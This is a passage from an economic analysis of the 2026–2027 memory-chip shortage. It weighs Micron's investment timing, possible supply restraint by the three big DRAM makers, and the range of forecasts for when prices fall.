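| Build and equip the factory now | +20 | −12 | +4 |
| Wait a year, then decide | +14 | 0 | +7 |
| Put up the building now, decide on equipment in a year | +20 | −5 | +7.5 |

Building everything now is profitable on average, but waiting is better because it avoids the $12 billion loss. Putting up only the building is better still, since the maker loses no time if demand turns out strong. (The example assumes that the equipment would not go in for a year anyway.)

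Micron's spending looks a little like the last row. It planned to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year, compared with about $14 billion in the whole of 2025, and to invest more in the second half. Most of the increase is for buildings. But a new factory needs its building first, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that Micron is keeping its options open.

Waiting becomes less attractive when a shortage is severe. If a year's delay cost the maker more than $12 billion of profit instead of $6 billion, building everything now would be better than waiting. Long construction times also make waiting less attractive. In *Investment Lags* (1996), the economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that uncertainty may not delay investment when projects take years, because a company that waits for good news can't sell the project's output until long after the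 news arrives.

Guarantees from customers also reduce the value of waiting. If agreements raised the value of the factory's output under weak demand from $8 billion to $16 billion, building everything now would gain $8 billion on average, more than in any earlier case. Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, attributed the higher spending to the agreements, which he said let the company see future demand clearly enough to build. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said they provided "added confidence" in Micron's results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Micron CEO bets fiscal 2027 tops a record 2026, raises capital spending* (2026).

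Phone and PC buyers affect these decisions even when makers build for AI companies, because the same factories can also serve the large consumer market. In the example, weak demand means AI companies pause and consumers stay away. If enough consumers returned to make the output worth $20 billion even after AI companies paused, the maker would break even in the bad case and gain $10 billion on average by building now. A lasting loss of phone buyers therefore makes a factory for server memory a riskier investment.

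Memory makers have reasons to worry about demand from AI buyers. Kang said big technology companies' capital spending had risen to more than 80 per cent of their operating cash flow, from less than 50 per cent in the past, and that Microsoft's had reached 96 per cent. Kang thought growth in that spending could slow in 2027 and fall to nearly zero in 2028.

Memory's contribution to the strain is uncertain. Deloitte cites estimates that memory takes roughly 30 per cent of large cloud companies' data-centre investment in 2026 and 36 per cent in 2027, whereas TrendForce puts its share of their capital spending at 47 per cent in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. If the lower estimates are right, cloud companies have much more room to keep buying.

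Some companies have begun to hesitate. TrendForce found that firms in the memory supply chain have been reviewing their production and sales plans for 2027 and 2028 since early in the last quarter of 2026. 第一财经's *需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) lists the reasons, including possible changes in American policy on data centres and in how Nvidia helps to finance neoclouds. However, none of the big three seems to have cancelled a DRAM factory.

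### Whether three makers are holding back supply

A less charitable explanation for the shortage is that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron restrict output to keep prices high. IDC's Soo Kyoum Kim wrote in June that makers had learned from earlier cycles and were exercising "deliberate capacity discipline". In April, TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) forecast that DRAM makers would earn $1.6 trillion in operating profit on revenue of $2 trillion from 2026 to 2028. It attributed the increase in its revenue forecast entirely to prices rather than volume. The shipment limits Han reported also fit this explanation.

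Large makers have reason to limit output even without a secret agreement. Suppose the elasticity of demand for DRAM is −0.2 and a maker has a third of the market. If it produces 3 per cent more, total supply grows by 1 per cent and the price falls by about 5 per cent. The maker's revenue falls by about 2 per cent, even before the cost of the extra chips. A maker with 5 per cent of the market that does the same lowers the price by only 0.75 per cent, so its revenue rises by about 2 per cent. Smaller firms such as CXMT thus have more reason to expand than the big three.

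Memory makers have also colluded before. Samsung and Hynix, as SK hynix was then called, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002. Samsung was fined $300 million and Hynix $185 million, while Micron avoided a fine by cooperating with investigators. American buyers later accused the three companies of colluding again during the shortage of 2016 to 2018, but the courts dismissed the case because the companies' similar behaviour was not enough to suggest an agreement.

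Micron can afford to spend more. It had $33.2 billion left after investment in the quarter to early September 2026, and it plans to eventually return all its excess cash to shareholders. But more money would not make the Boise factory open much sooner. Deloitte expects the three big memory makers to invest more than four times as much in 2027 as in 2024, which suggests they don't plan to keep supply scarce for long.

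TrendForce expects NAND flash makers to invest $29.9 billion in 2027, or about 7 per cent of their forecast revenue, according to 권. Prices are so high that even this small share is enough to raise output by 25 to 30 per cent and push the market into oversupply. A low ratio of investment to revenue is therefore weak evidence that DRAM makers are holding back.

NAND also has more competing makers than DRAM. The Chinese maker YMTC supplied 14 per cent of the world's NAND in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK hynix, and TrendForce says it has become more flexible about price. If the big DRAM makers are restraining output, they can probably do so only because they have fewer rivals.

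Construction times and the cuts of 2023 explain most of the DRAM shortage through 2027, because a new site approved after prices rose sharply could not open by then. From 2028, it will be easier to tell whether makers are deliberately holding back supply. If they leave finished clean rooms empty while customers are offering long-term agreements, it would be hard to argue that they are merely being cautious.

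### When the shortage might end

Forecasts for the end of the shortage range from 2027 to 2030 or later. *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026) reports one of the earliest, from the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell.

| Forecaster | Supply and prices |
|---|---|
| Sigmaintell, September 2026 | Gap between supply and demand narrows significantly in 2027; market may shrink in 2029 |
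| TrendForce, November 2026 | DRAM stays short in 2027 but prices level off; prices fall from early 2028 |
| Counterpoint, October 2026 | Prices steady through 2027, then perhaps 20–30% lower in 2028 |
| IDC, December 2026 | Some relief in the second half of 2028 |
| Samsung, October 2026 | Shortage continues through 2028 |
| Deloitte, 2026 | Tight supply until 2029 or even 2030 |
| Micron, September 2026 | Financial years 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026; no end in sight |

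Samsung and Micron benefit when customers believe memory will stay scarce, because that belief encourages them to sign agreements. But the two companies also know more than anyone else about their own factories.

Much of the disagreement is about AI demand in 2028. Deloitte's date depends on large cloud companies continuing to want more memory. TrendForce expects growth in server shipments to slow in 2028 while DRAM output keeps rising strongly, which would ease the shortage. すまほん!! reports that in TrendForce's pessimistic scenario, the slowdown starts in 2027, server makers cut their purchases, companies throughout the supply chain run down their stocks, and DRAM prices start falling in the last quarter of that year.

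None of these forecasts of tight supply depends on a large return of phone and PC buyers. TrendForce thinks demand for consumer DRAM may grow less than expected in 2027. Deloitte expects device makers to keep facing high prices and does not assume their sales will recover.

IDC expects only the small rebound in 2028 described earlier, according to TechSpot. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that IDC's analysts doubt PC sales would rebound even if AI demand cooled. Ubrani and Reith (2026) had already written in March that higher prices would weaken long-term demand for PCs and tablets.

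Counterpoint's forecast relies more on consumers. Kang expects makers to redirect memory from servers to phones, cars and other products in 2028, and therefore calls the coming price fall a return to normal rather than a glut. This assumes that buyers of those products will want the memory. If IDC is right about those buyers, the extra supply would push prices down further than Kang expects.

IDC has repeatedly pushed back its date for when the shortage will ease. In February 2026, IDC (2026) thought the shortage would probably last well into 2027. By June, IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) forecast no meaningful relief before the end of 2027. Six months later, the date had moved back by at least another six months. In July, TrendForce still expected DRAM prices to keep rising throughout 2027.

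Memory would stay expensive even under the optimistic forecasts. If conventional DRAM prices followed the midpoints of TrendForce's forecasts through 2027 and then fell by 25 per cent, they would still be more than five times as high as in the third quarter of 2025. With memory at that price, a phone maker that had dropped its $80 models would have little reason to bring them back.

### Whether memory is still cyclical

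"Memory is no longer a cyclical commodity," Kim wrote in June. In the old cycle, as Kim described it, demand surged, prices spiked, supply caught up and prices corrected. Kim argued that compounding AI demand had ended this pattern for products including data-centre storage.

NAND flash has since begun to follow the old pattern. Prices rose sharply, makers invested, and prices now look likely to fall in 2027, partly because Chinese buyers cut orders for data-centre drives, one of the products that Kim thought had escaped the cycle.

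DRAM has not yet faced the same test. Prices rose for nine quarters in a row before the crash of late 2018, so the current run of increases is not good evidence that the cycle has ended. Counting from late 2025, the increases would have to continue until the end of 2027 to match the earlier run.

Long-term agreements are a more important change. Bertolazzi argues in *The memory cycle, rewritten* that they could make future downturns less severe, since many now set minimum prices. But they protect prices only for the memory they cover. If agreements cover half of output and the market has a surplus of 10 per cent, customers without agreements have to buy 20 per cent more to absorb it, and the price they pay has to fall far enough for them to do so.

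A DRAM glut would require output to grow faster than server demand, with too few other buyers to take the rest. Suppose servers use 60 units of DRAM in 2027 and all other products use 40, and supply grows 25 per cent in 2028, to 125 units. The table below shows how the price changes if other buyers' elasticity is −0.5, as in the earlier example of phones with less memory. The columns show how much other buyers want in 2028 at the 2027 price.

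| Growth in server use | 10% less | The same | 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −23% | −5% | +15% |
| 20% | −54% | −43% | −31% |
| 0% | −69% | −62% | −54% |

Server growth matters most, but a lasting loss of phone and PC buyers makes every outcome worse for makers. If those buyers return, the fall is smaller, and with server growth of 40 per cent the shortage would last longer. The falls in this example are somewhat too large because AI companies would also buy more memory as it got cheaper. But the example also leaves out stockpiles, which would deepen the fall if companies stopped buying and used them up.

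Makers could remain profitable through all of these falls. Micron's gross margin reached 87 per cent in the quarter to early September 2026, so its products cost about 13 cents to make for every dollar of sales. If its costs stayed the same, its prices could drop by 69 per cent and still be more than twice its production costs. Prices would have to fall by 87 per cent to wipe out the margin, which is less than the 95 per cent drop in 1985. Depreciation on the new factories will raise costs, so a somewhat smaller fall would then wipe it out.
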